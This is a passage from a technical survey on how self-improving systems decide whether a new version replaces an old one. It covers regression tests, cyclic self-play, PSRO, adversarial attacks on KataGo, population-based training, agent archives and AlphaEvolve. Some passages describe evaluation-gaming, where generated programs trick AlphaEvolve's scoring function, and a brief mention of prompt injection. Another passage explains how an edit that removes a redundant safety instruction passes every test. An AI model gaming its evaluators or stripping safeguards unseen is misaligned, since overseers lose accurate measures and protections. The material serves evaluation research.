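Losses accumulated under the incumbent anchor in the simulations. In the problem built from separate skills, 15% of runs had lost a category after 100 decisions, 40% after 200 and 58% after 300. The prompt runs had only about four accepted edits each, too few to show this accumulation. They support checking every category, but they don't show which anchor is better.

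Without a category check, 13 of the 30 prompt runs lost a category at some point. In all 13, the average was above its starting value when the loss appeared. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. Later edits had reversed the losses in all 13 runs by the final prompt, so testing only that prompt would have missed every case. These temporary losses would have done little harm if the prompt went into use only at the end.

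Protecting old abilities slows progress. In the prompt runs, the starting anchor gained 6 points less than keep-if-better, and the best-so-far anchor gained 10 points less. The best-so-far anchor is stricter because each improvement sets a new level that the system may not fall below. In two of the simulated problems, both anchors accepted only a few edits when the categories conflicted strongly. When they conflicted less, the starting anchor reduced gains only slightly in two problems, but the loop that edited a list of rules gained only 16 points with it, compared with 44 under keep-if-better.

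A pipeline could instead keep the incumbent as the anchor and allow no loss, as an ordinary software test does. In the simulations, this prevented nearly all large losses, but progress was slower than with a starting anchor and a 5-point tolerance. In the problem with gradual tuning, the gain was 14 points instead of 31.

Formal guarantees sacrifice far more of the possible improvement. When Hamm and Zhang set the margin high enough for their theorems to apply, none of 608,743 accepted edits lowered the true average. But with 100 items per category, the required margin was 19 points, and the gates accepted only one edit in 18,000 runs. With 1,200 items per category (7,200 per decision) and a moderate level of conflict, the starting anchor recovered 42% of the gain possible with exact measurement. The guaranteed limit on a category's loss was still 19 points, although the actual losses were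 smaller.

Dividing the test into more categories makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a candidate is equal to the incumbent, each category has 100 items, and the two disagree on a tenth of them. The candidate will appear to lose more than 5 points in any one category about 4% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 22% with six categories and about 88% with fifty. A designer who wants to protect many narrow abilities needs more items for each, or a wider tolerance.

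### Stored regression tests

Software developers protect old behaviour by keeping a test for each thing that must continue to work. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents with a library of skills. For each skill, a language model writes eight tests based on records of the skill's past successes and failures. Some check the answer, some check that the agent took a necessary step, and others check for a known mistake.

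Checking a skill's individual steps can reveal faults that don't show up in its answers. In one example, an edit gives a search skill a better ranking method but drops the step that removes duplicate passages. The answers stay correct on searches without duplicates, but a test for the missing step fails.

The system adopts an edit that passes every test. If critical failures make up more than half of the tests, it rejects the edit at once. Otherwise, the proposer sees the failures and gets up to three attempts to repair the edit. Across three benchmarks and four proposers, the average loss of accuracy on old tasks fell from 13.9 to 5.0 points. Accuracy on new tasks was 1.0 point lower, and the tests added about 14% to the cost in the default setup.

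Repairs are much of the reason the system could learn new tasks with little loss on old ones. In one setting, rejecting faulty edits outright led to a loss of 7.6 points on old tasks and an accuracy of 57.7% on new ones, compared with 7.3 points and 60.9% when repairs were allowed. Keeping the same tests during a repair was also important. When the system wrote new tests for each repaired candidate, 24% of the repaired versions it accepted damaged old abilities, compared with 9% when it kept the same tests.

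But the stored tests can drift too. Every 50 rounds the system rewrites them from recent records, and by the end of a run they covered only 78% of the behaviours protected at the start. Carrying the critical tests over raised coverage to 91%. However, a test written from a mistaken answer will block the correction for as long as it is kept. When Yi and colleagues planted such mistakes, the tests blocked 31% of correct fixes. Retiring tests that contradicted a known correct answer reduced this to 8%.

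### Abilities that no test covers

All of these methods protect only the abilities that someone has thought to test. In the experiments by Yi and colleagues, performance on an old task fell after 4% of accepted updates when a stored test covered the task, and after 18% when none did. The tests also caught only 52% of the resulting faults when five skills changed at once, compared with 71% for smaller changes.

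A score for correct answers can miss some losses, such as responses becoming less complete. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of forgetting after further training, found that after training on legal material, Llama models covered 14.1% less of what a full response should contain, and Gemma models covered 18.5% less.

Redundant safeguards are even harder to protect. Suppose an agent's instructions tell it in two separate places to ask before deleting files. Removing one of these instructions changes no test result, so every gate in this section could accept an edit that does so while improving something else. The agent then depends on the remaining instruction, and a later edit that removes it would cause a failure. Hamm and Zhang acknowledge that their rule has no defence against the first removal, because the rule compares only scores.

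## When new versions beat each other in circles

If a gate tests each candidate only against the incumbent, a series of promotions can end where it began.

Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 63% of the time and divides the rest evenly between paper and scissors. A candidate that prefers paper just as strongly scores 60% against it, counting a draw as half a win. A candidate that prefers scissors then scores 60% against the paper player, and one that prefers rock scores 60% against the scissors player. Each of these three candidates would pass AlphaGo Zero's 400-game match about 98% of the time, even though the third plays exactly like the first version.

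If Elo ratings come only from the gate's own matches, each 60% result adds 70 points, so the third successor is rated 210 points above an earlier version that plays identically. If every version plays every other, each of the three scores 60% against one rival and 40% against the other, and all three get the same rating. Equal ratings are a fairer summary, but they don't show that one version is favored in every match.

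The safest player in this game picks one of the three moves at random, with equal probability, and scores 50% on average against any opponent. AlphaGo Zero's gate would reject it about 98% of the time.

### How much of a game is circular

Most games are neither fully circular nor free of circles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any two-player game of this kind splits into a transitive part, which a single rating can describe, and a cyclic part, which it can't. Write $\varphi(v,w)$ for version $v$'s lead over version $w$, meaning its score minus one half. Then

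$$\varphi(v,w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v,w),$$

where $f(v)$ is $v$'s average lead over the whole population and $c$ is the cyclic remainder, which averages zero for every player.

For example, suppose B scores 70% against A, C scores 70% against B, and C and A are even. If a lead is a score minus 50%, B leads A by 20 points and C leads B by 20. Counting each version's even score against itself, the average leads are −6.7 points for A, zero for B and 6.7 for C. The transitive part of a lead is the difference between two versions' averages, so only 6.7 points of each 20-point lead are transitive. The other 13.3 come from a cycle, which cancels C's 13.3-point transitive lead over A. Elo would have predicted from the two gate matches alone that C scores 84% against A.

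Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that real games are typically shaped like a spinning top, where height is transitive strength and width is the number of cycles among players of that strength. There are many cycles at middling strength and few near the top. They proved that a wide class of games has this structure and found it in nine games they tested. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same shape in more than 10,000 human games of Chinese chess, and gives an example of checkpoints from one AlphaZero-style training run that beat each other in a circle.

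If this is right, matches against the incumbent are least reliable in the middle of training. Testing against a pool of versions helps, since a candidate that beats every member of a cycle can't belong to it. The pool has to be larger when there are more cycles. But records of human play contain only the strategies that people have tried, so they may miss cycles among strong players.

### The gate as a curator

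*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for self-play that allows for such a pool. The framework has a store of past versions, a rule for drawing opponents from it, and a curator, also called the gating function, which determines which versions to add and which to discard. In these terms, AlphaZero's curator keeps only the latest network, but a curator could also keep every version.

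A pool would have stopped the circle in the opening example at the second promotion. The scissors player scores 60% against the paper player but 40% against the original rock player, an average of 50%, so it fails a 55% test.

Hernandez and colleagues compared several ways of choosing training opponents in a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors, in which players remember the last three rounds. They saved 100 checkpoints from each training run and played them all against each other. When agents trained only against the latest version, each checkpoint usually beat the one just before it but alternated between winning and losing against older ones. When opponents were drawn evenly from the full history, most checkpoints beat most of their predecessors. When opponents came only from the more recent half of the history, checkpoints often lost to versions that had just left the pool. Each result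 comes from one run, though Hernandez and colleagues describe the behaviour as typical of many runs.

Training can mix current and past opponents. OpenAI's Dota 2 team, as Hernandez and colleagues recount, played 80% of its training games against the latest version and 20% against past ones, favouring those it could still learn most from. KataGo's public training run rates its networks against a variety of others "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". By late 2026 it had used 2.1 million rating games, about 2% as many as its 106 million training games. The project warns that the ratings may still be somewhat inflated, because its networks play only each other.

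A plain average over the pool can be high even when the candidate usually loses to a strong version. For example, a candidate that scores 90% against each of nine old, weak versions and 30% against one strong version averages 84%. The gate therefore needs a rule for weighting opponents.

### Fictitious play and response oracles

The oldest method for cyclic games is *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, the learner finds the best reply to the average of all strategies so far and adds that reply to the pool. Starting from a player that always chooses rock, the first reply is paper. The second is paper again, since it beats rock and draws with paper. If the learner breaks ties by switching moves, the pool holds four rock players, three paper players and three scissors players by the tenth round.

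The individual replies keep cycling, but their average approaches the unbeatable mixture of one third each. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average always converges to an equilibrium. A gate that installs only the newest reply therefore discards the mixture, which is the result worth keeping. This also explains why plain self-play, surprisingly, did at least as well as the other schemes when Hernandez and colleagues compared whole sets of checkpoints. Self-play had quickly passed through rock, paper and scissors, and a mixture of those three can imitate almost any strategy in that game.

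*Policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, calculate the mixture directly. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method, which repeats three steps:

1. Play the stored versions against each other to complete a table of results.
2. Solve the table for a mixture of versions, usually a Nash equilibrium, in which no stored version scores more than 50% against the mixture.
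3. Train a new version against opponents drawn from that mixture, and add it to the store.

Suppose the store contains A, B and C, which form a cycle with unequal leads. The training step then produces D:

| Version | Score against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Weight before D | Weight after D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 80% | 55% | 33% | 57% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 14% |
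| C | 20% | 70% | 50% | 40% | 17% | 0% |
| D | 45% | 70% | 60% | 50% | – | 29% |

In a three-way cycle, each version's weight is proportional to the lead between the other two. B gets half the weight because A leads C by 30 points, while the other leads are 20 and 10. D scores $\tfrac13(45) + \tfrac12(70) + \tfrac16(60) = 60\%$ against this mixture, so it exploits a weakness in the pool even though it loses to A. Solving the table again with D included removes C and gives the largest weight to A, the oldest version. A gate that tested D only against C would have replaced C with D.

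If training can't produce a version that scores above 50% against the mixture, it has found no way to exploit the mixture. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) points out that the guarantees for Nash-based PSRO don't extend beyond two-player zero-sum games.

Completing the table for 100 versions takes about two million games, because there are 4,950 pairs and each plays 400 games. A gate that tests each version only against its predecessor needs about 40,000. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the games needed to fill the table as the method's main use of computing power.

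The rule for adding a version also matters. Hernandez and colleagues stored a new version once it won a set share of its recent matches against the mixture. With a threshold of 60% over 30 matches, the store grew to 332 versions and the run took more than two days. A player no better than its opponents wins at least 18 of 30 matches about 18% of the time, so many of those versions probably got in by luck. With a threshold of 85%, the store never gained a second version. The initial version played almost at random, which is close to unbeatable in that game, so no successor could reach the threshold.

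### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar trained against a large pool of opponents in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build armies while seeing only part of the map. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players with each of the game's three races. Its league trained twelve agents at once. Three were main agents, meant to become strong all-round players, and the other nine were exploiters, meant to find weaknesses.

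| Role | Opponents | When the league stores a frozen copy | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents and stored versions | Every 2 billion training steps | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | Main agents, including earlier versions | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Restarts from a network trained on human games |
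| League exploiter | All stored versions | When it beats all of them in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | Restarts with 25% probability |

The time limits prevent the stall that Hernandez and colleagues saw at 85%, because the league eventually stores a copy even if the agent never reaches 70%. Restarting an exploiter makes it look for a new weakness instead of slowly becoming another all-round player.

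Main agents played about half their games against stored versions, and played more often against the ones they lost to most often. For example, if an agent beats three stored versions 90%, 70% and 40% of the time, dividing these games in proportion to its loss rates gives the three versions 10%, 30% and 60% of them. An even split would waste a third of the games on an opponent the agent already beats easily. Another 35% of games were ordinary self-play, which speeds up learning. The remaining 15% were mainly against past main exploiters and old main agents that the current one could no longer beat.

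The researchers also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time. Adding exploiters to a league of main agents raised the main agents' Elo and made the population harder to exploit. A separate experiment compared ways to choose opponents. Pure self-play reached nearly the same Elo as a mixture of self-play and weighted past opponents, but its lowest win rate against its own past versions was much worse. A gate based on Elo alone would have treated the two methods as almost equal.

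The league takes far more computation to train than ordinary self-play, since most of its agents serve only as opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes this significant increase.

### Searching for the worst opponent

A player's *exploitability* is how much it loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. An opponent that always plays paper scores 72% against the rock-heavy player from the opening example. The paper-heavy and scissors-heavy players are equally exploitable, so the two promotions and the return to rock left exploitability unchanged.

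Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible positions. Researchers can instead train an adversary against one fixed player. The adversary's success gives a lower bound on that player's exploitability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this to KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During tree search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but couldn't read the weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program, so training started against early KataGo checkpoints, moved on to later ones, and then gradually increased how much KataGo searched.

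The first adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. After a simple patch restricted KataGo's passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program, they found a more fundamental weakness. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually predicted a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the original program searching 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when the program searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an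 hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

This adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. The three form a cycle that includes one of the strongest Go players in existence. Under the spinning-top picture, such cycles should be rare near the top, but nobody had sampled a player this odd. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had found the weakness before.

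One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the same attack from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Although the adversary loses to amateurs, it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without further training.

### Three defences

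KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions like those in the attack, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested whether new adversaries could beat this defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

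| Defended network | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Attack positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
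| Nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All the adversaries in the table won by attacking rings of stones, though the rings differed in shape. The transformer's high percentage is mainly due to its short training. Another adversary used a quite different method to beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, at 512 positions per move. It led KataGo to give away two stones where a rule against repeating the board then prevented KataGo from recapturing.

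The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won 81% of its games against a shallow search, but only 4% when the nine-round network searched 4,096 positions. Still, none of the networks learned to handle all the attack positions reliably, though amateurs can do so easily.

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work, KataGo's developer explains why the fault persists. Fights around a ring can vary in countless ways, including the ring's size, the state of the group inside it, and how much room each group has. Ordinary self-play rarely produces such rings, and what the network learns from other fights doesn't carry over well. Each adversary finds one or two of the many weak spots and then gains little from finding others.

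*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in a network that resists the attack better and judges ring positions more accurately. According to Tseng and colleagues, the network was still vulnerable on a set of positions from the original attack. KataGo switched to transformers for self-play in August 2026. They play better with the same amount of computing, but the earlier transformer's losses are a good reason to test them against new adversaries.

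### What self-play matches miss and what a search costs

Successive KataGo versions share this weakness, much as Braun's neighbouring chess networks shared their trouble with endings. When two of them play each other, neither has learned to steer the game towards a ring of stones, so the weakness seldom affects the result, however many games they play. Adding past versions to the pool helps only if one of them has learned the attack.

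Such a gate can also reject a safer successor. The nine-round network had learned to beat the original adversary, but it won only 34% of ordinary games against the undefended network, so it would have practically no chance of passing either AlphaGo Zero's gate or KataGo's. A player preparing for a tournament between ordinary programs would prefer the old network, while someone who expects deliberate attacks might accept the loss of strength.

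Searching for a worst-case opponent takes far more computing than a gate match. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the nine-round network took 1,401 GPU-days to train. By late 2026, KataGo's public run had produced 958 networks. An attack of that size on each would take about 1.3 million GPU-days, roughly thirty times the computing that had gone into KataGo's training by May 2024. Even in the nine-round defence, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the network to resist them.

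A project could therefore search for new attacks only before major releases and use stored adversaries for routine tests. Playing against stored adversaries takes little compute and would show whether an old weakness had returned, but it is much less informative about new attacks. The nine-round network beat all eight adversaries it had trained against, then lost most of its games to the ninth when it searched 4,096 positions per move.

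Failing to find a successful adversary is also weak evidence that a network is safe. In three of the nine rounds, the new adversary did poorly, which made the network it attacked look robust. The final adversary beat all three of those networks. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck during training.

Training attackers and defenders together may make the search more useful. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies this to language models and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender and worse against others. With joint training, the defenders' resistance to attacks they had not trained on rose fairly steadily. This result is encouraging for a gate that must test many successive candidates, but it measures average resistance to a set of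 attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works.

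## Choosing among many candidates at once

AlphaStar's league stored old versions as opponents. Other systems keep many versions so that any of them can produce the next one. These systems have no single incumbent, so the designer has to decide which versions to keep and which to build on.

### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, developed such a method for tuning hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that ordinary training leaves fixed. Between 10 and 80 networks train in parallel, each with its own settings. At intervals, each network goes through three steps:

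1. The system measures its score, for example the average reward over its last ten episodes of a game.
2. If the selection rule finds the network too weak, it takes over the weights and settings of a stronger one.
3. After copying, the system multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

Under *truncation selection*, a network in the bottom 20% of the population copies a random member of the top 20%. Under *t-test selection*, a network is compared with one random member and copies it only if that member's average is higher and the difference is statistically significant.

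Truncation selection makes no allowance for noise, so in a population of 40 equally good networks, eight would still copy others in every round. These copies do little direct harm, but they reduce variety. In one of the experiments, which had 45 networks and ran for 200 rounds, copying alone would on average have left every network descended from the same original after about 150 rounds if all 45 had been equally good. The t-test rule makes far fewer pointless copies, but with ten episodes per network, it can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more.

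The method improved results in every area the group tried:

| Task | Measure | Without copying | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D maze and exploration games | Share of human score | 93% | 106% |
| Four Atari games | Share of human score | 147% | 181% |
| Six StarCraft II exercises | Share of human score | 36% | 39% |
| English–German translation | BLEU (overlap with human translations) | 22.30 | 22.65 |
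| Image generation | Inception score | 6.45 | 6.89 |

The baseline for the games was an equal number of networks with random settings, and for translation it was a heavily hand-tuned schedule. The translation gain was 0.52 on the data used for selection and 0.35 on separate test data, a mild case of the winner's curse.

The details of the selection rule seem to matter less than population size. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes worse results, while 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains. *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*, a 2023 study of a later version, found that replacing the bottom 25% worked only slightly better than replacing 10% or 50%.

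A network that wins these comparisons doesn't necessarily have the best settings for a whole training run. Jaderberg and colleagues trained new networks using only the settings found by the end of a run, and these networks did worse than networks whose settings changed during training.

### Favouring quick gains

The method's main fault is that it favors whatever raises the score soonest. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) illustrates this with the learning rate. Good hand-tuned schedules often keep the rate high for much of training and lower it later. But lowering it usually raises the score quickly, because smaller steps let the network settle, so the method tends to lower it too early.

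Suppose two networks score 60, and the first lowers its learning rate and reaches 64 by the next comparison. The second then copies the first, even if the second would have reached 75 by keeping a high rate for longer. A more accurate test wouldn't prevent this, since the first network is better at that moment.

The 2021 method addresses this by considering how fast a network is improving as well as its current score. *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021) describes another variant, which changes how the system picks new settings but keeps truncation selection, so it can still favour quick gains.

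### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

Population-based training discards its weakest networks. An *archive* keeps versions that are not the best, in case one of them leads to something better.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a new coding agent enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase. It doesn't have to match its parent's score. About 51% of new agents in the SWE-bench run qualified. Most of the selection therefore happens when the system chooses which agent will produce the next one. Zhang and colleagues give each agent the weight

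$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of test tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the weaker agent is nearly three times as likely to be the next parent.

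Running 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, so the system tests agents in stages. Every agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt another 50. An agent that solves more than 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts 140 more. The top agents get the most testing because a lucky score would do the most harm there. An agent that scores below 40% through bad luck doesn't get the extra 140 tasks, but it can still become a parent.

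The rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench was measured on tasks that the system also used for selection. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. There was still a real improvement, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which that run had never used.

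Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The last row may overstate the benefit of archives, because that version replaced the incumbent with any new agent that could still edit code, however low its score, so it had almost no gate. The version that always built on the highest scorer is much closer to keep-if-better. The full system beat it by about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, where 8 points is only four of 50 tasks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no such figure for the reduced versions.

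The best agent's ancestry is another reason to keep weaker versions. Two of its ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A keep-if-better rule would have rejected both and lost the line that led to the best agent. They may not have been truly worse, though, since a score on 60 tasks can easily be off by six points.

The system can't change its rule for choosing parents or the step that turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next edit. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes that step editable and keeps the archive.

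### Judging an agent by its descendants

The weights above assume that agents with higher scores make better parents. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

Their system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

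$$\text{lineage score} = \frac{\text{tests passed by the agent and its descendants}}{\text{all tests they attempted}}$$

This score had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success when agents with more test results were given more weight. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left out the branch that contained the best descendant. Without the weighting, the advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41.

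The system chooses parents by *Thompson sampling*. For each lineage, it draws a random success rate that is plausible given the lineage's passes and failures, then picks the agent whose lineage has the highest draw. Draws for a lineage with few results vary widely, so the system sometimes picks it despite a low score. The draws vary less as the budget runs out.

The system creates and tests agents in separate steps, and each test is a single task, so it can stop testing a poor agent after a few failures. Its rule for adding agents allows about 55 agents in 800 tests, an average of 15 tests each. If the system gave every agent 60 tests, the same 800 would cover only 13 agents.

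Starting from the same agent, which solved 40% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% (34 tasks) and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% (32 tasks). A two-task difference is very weak evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produces a better final agent. It more clearly used less computing time, 517 CPU-hours against 1,231, though some of that reduction comes from running more steps in parallel.

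A longer run with 8,000 tests raised the score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new tasks.

### A weak parent with a strong child

An invented family tree shows how the two rules differ. The starting agent has two children, A and B. A has two children, and B has one. Every agent has attempted the same 60 tasks.

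| Agent | Tasks solved | Darwin: chance of being the next parent | Huxley: lineage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 (40%) | 5% | 45% |
| A | 30 (50%) | 10% | 45% |
| B | 21 (35%) | 5% | 47.5% |
| A1, child of A | 27 (45%) | 22% | 45% |
| A2, child of A | 24 (40%) | 16% | 40% |
| B1, child of B | 36 (60%) | 42% | 60% |

Keep-if-better would have accepted A and rejected B, so B1, the best agent in the tree, would never have existed. Both archives keep B, and once B1 appears, both are more likely to build on B1 than on any other agent.

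B1's success raises B's lineage score above A's, so the Huxley rule becomes more likely to choose B to produce another child. But the Darwin rule becomes less likely to choose B, because B now has a child and its own score hasn't changed.

But just before B1 existed, the Huxley rule would have chosen B only about 3% of the time, compared with about 17% for the Darwin rule. In a real run, the Huxley system would have fewer results for each agent, so its draws would vary more and B's chance would be higher. Still, lineage scores mainly help to exploit a line that has already done well, and finding such a line depends on sometimes choosing weak, untried agents.

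### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a database of earlier programs to search for better ones. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that scores each new version. The system takes a parent program and several others from the database, and a language model uses them to write a change to the parent (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system then scores the new program and adds it to the database if it is promising.

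A full evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, so users can set up an *evaluation cascade*, in which a program moves on to harder tests only if it does well on easier ones. Suppose the first stage takes one hour and rejects 90% of programs. The average computing time per program then falls from 100 hours to 11. But the cascade may reject a program that does poorly on the easy cases but would have been the best on the hard ones.

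The database ranks programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some when it is full, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques for keeping the programs varied. In island models, groups of programs evolve mostly separately. MAP-Elites sorts programs by traits such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a long program can stay in the database even if a short one scores higher.

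AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement on Strassen's method for this case in 56 years. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. It also produced a program that sped up the training of the language model AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company regularly used the system in designing its TPU chips.

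The mathematical results are more trustworthy than a coding agent's benchmark score because the checks are exact. A method that multiplies matrices correctly with 48 multiplications is a real improvement, no matter how many programs the system tried first. Other evaluation functions are less reliable. AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluation function, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) notes that the programs it generates sometimes trick the function, for example by returning an unexpected type of data.

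### Would repeated attempts do as well?

A search that runs thousands of tests also makes thousands of attempts at the tasks, and extra attempts can raise a score even when the agent is no better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared using computation to search for a better agent with using it to make more attempts. The study tested Agentic Harness Engineering, which repeatedly rewrites an agent's scaffold, on 89 command-line tasks and allowed each approach five attempts per task.

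Without access to the tasks' tests, the starting scaffold solved an average of 68.2% of tasks across three models. Making five independent attempts and letting the model pick the best raised this to 72.3%, while the rewritten scaffold solved 67.4%. When the tests were available, at least one of five independent attempts passed on 82.0% of tasks, compared with 79.0% for the five attempts in the scaffold search. The scaffold selected by the search solved only 69.7% in a single attempt.

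Repeated attempts have to be run again on every new task, whereas a better scaffold can be reused. The more important comparison is therefore on tasks that weren't used in the search, where the starting and rewritten scaffolds both averaged 63.2%. But this test had only 34 tasks and two runs per model, so it could have missed a gain of a few points. The search was also short, with five rounds compared to the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80.

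The same question applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, which would have paid for the starting agent to attempt each of the 60 tasks about 63 times. Some of its gain came from repeated attempts, since its edits included trying a task several times and having a model choose the best answer. Results on other benchmarks suggest it also found reusable improvements, but a comparison at equal cost per task would show how much they add.

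Rewriting the scaffold worked much better in long, unfamiliar games. On 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to discover the rules by playing, it scored 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 43.3 for repeated refinement on the same budget. With GPT-5.6 Terra, it scored 38.2, compared with 21.1. The agents wrote tools, for example to compare successive screens. However, they adapted a separate scaffold to each game, so these gains don't show that one improved scaffold would help across many games.

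### How much depends on the run

Most of these searches are too expensive to repeat many times, so a lucky run can look like a better method. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured this in two systems that write notes after each web-browsing task and use them on later tasks. Neither system has an archive of tested versions or checks that a new note helps before keeping it.

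Each experiment was run three times. In 17 of 24 cases, results varied more from run to run for agents that kept notes than for an agent that kept none. On one group of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without notes and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank, one of the note-keeping systems. Three runs give only a rough measure of spread, but gaps this large could easily change which of two methods ranks higher when each is run only once.

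ReasoningBank's effect also depended on the order of the tasks. In the benchmark's usual order, which mostly goes from easy to hard, it raised the success rate by 1.5 points, which was within the noise. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the rate by 4.5 points. Some notes contained advice the agent couldn't follow, such as calling a website's programming interface when it could only use a browser. Giving the note-writing model clearer instructions, feedback from the environment and the grading criteria recovered 31% of the loss.

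## Language models trained on their own output

Most of the agents above changed their scaffolds but not the language model. Other loops change the model's weights by training it on text it has written. In a typical round, the model writes problems, answers or both, the system discards some of them, and training on the rest produces the next version. That version usually replaces the old one without having to outperform it.

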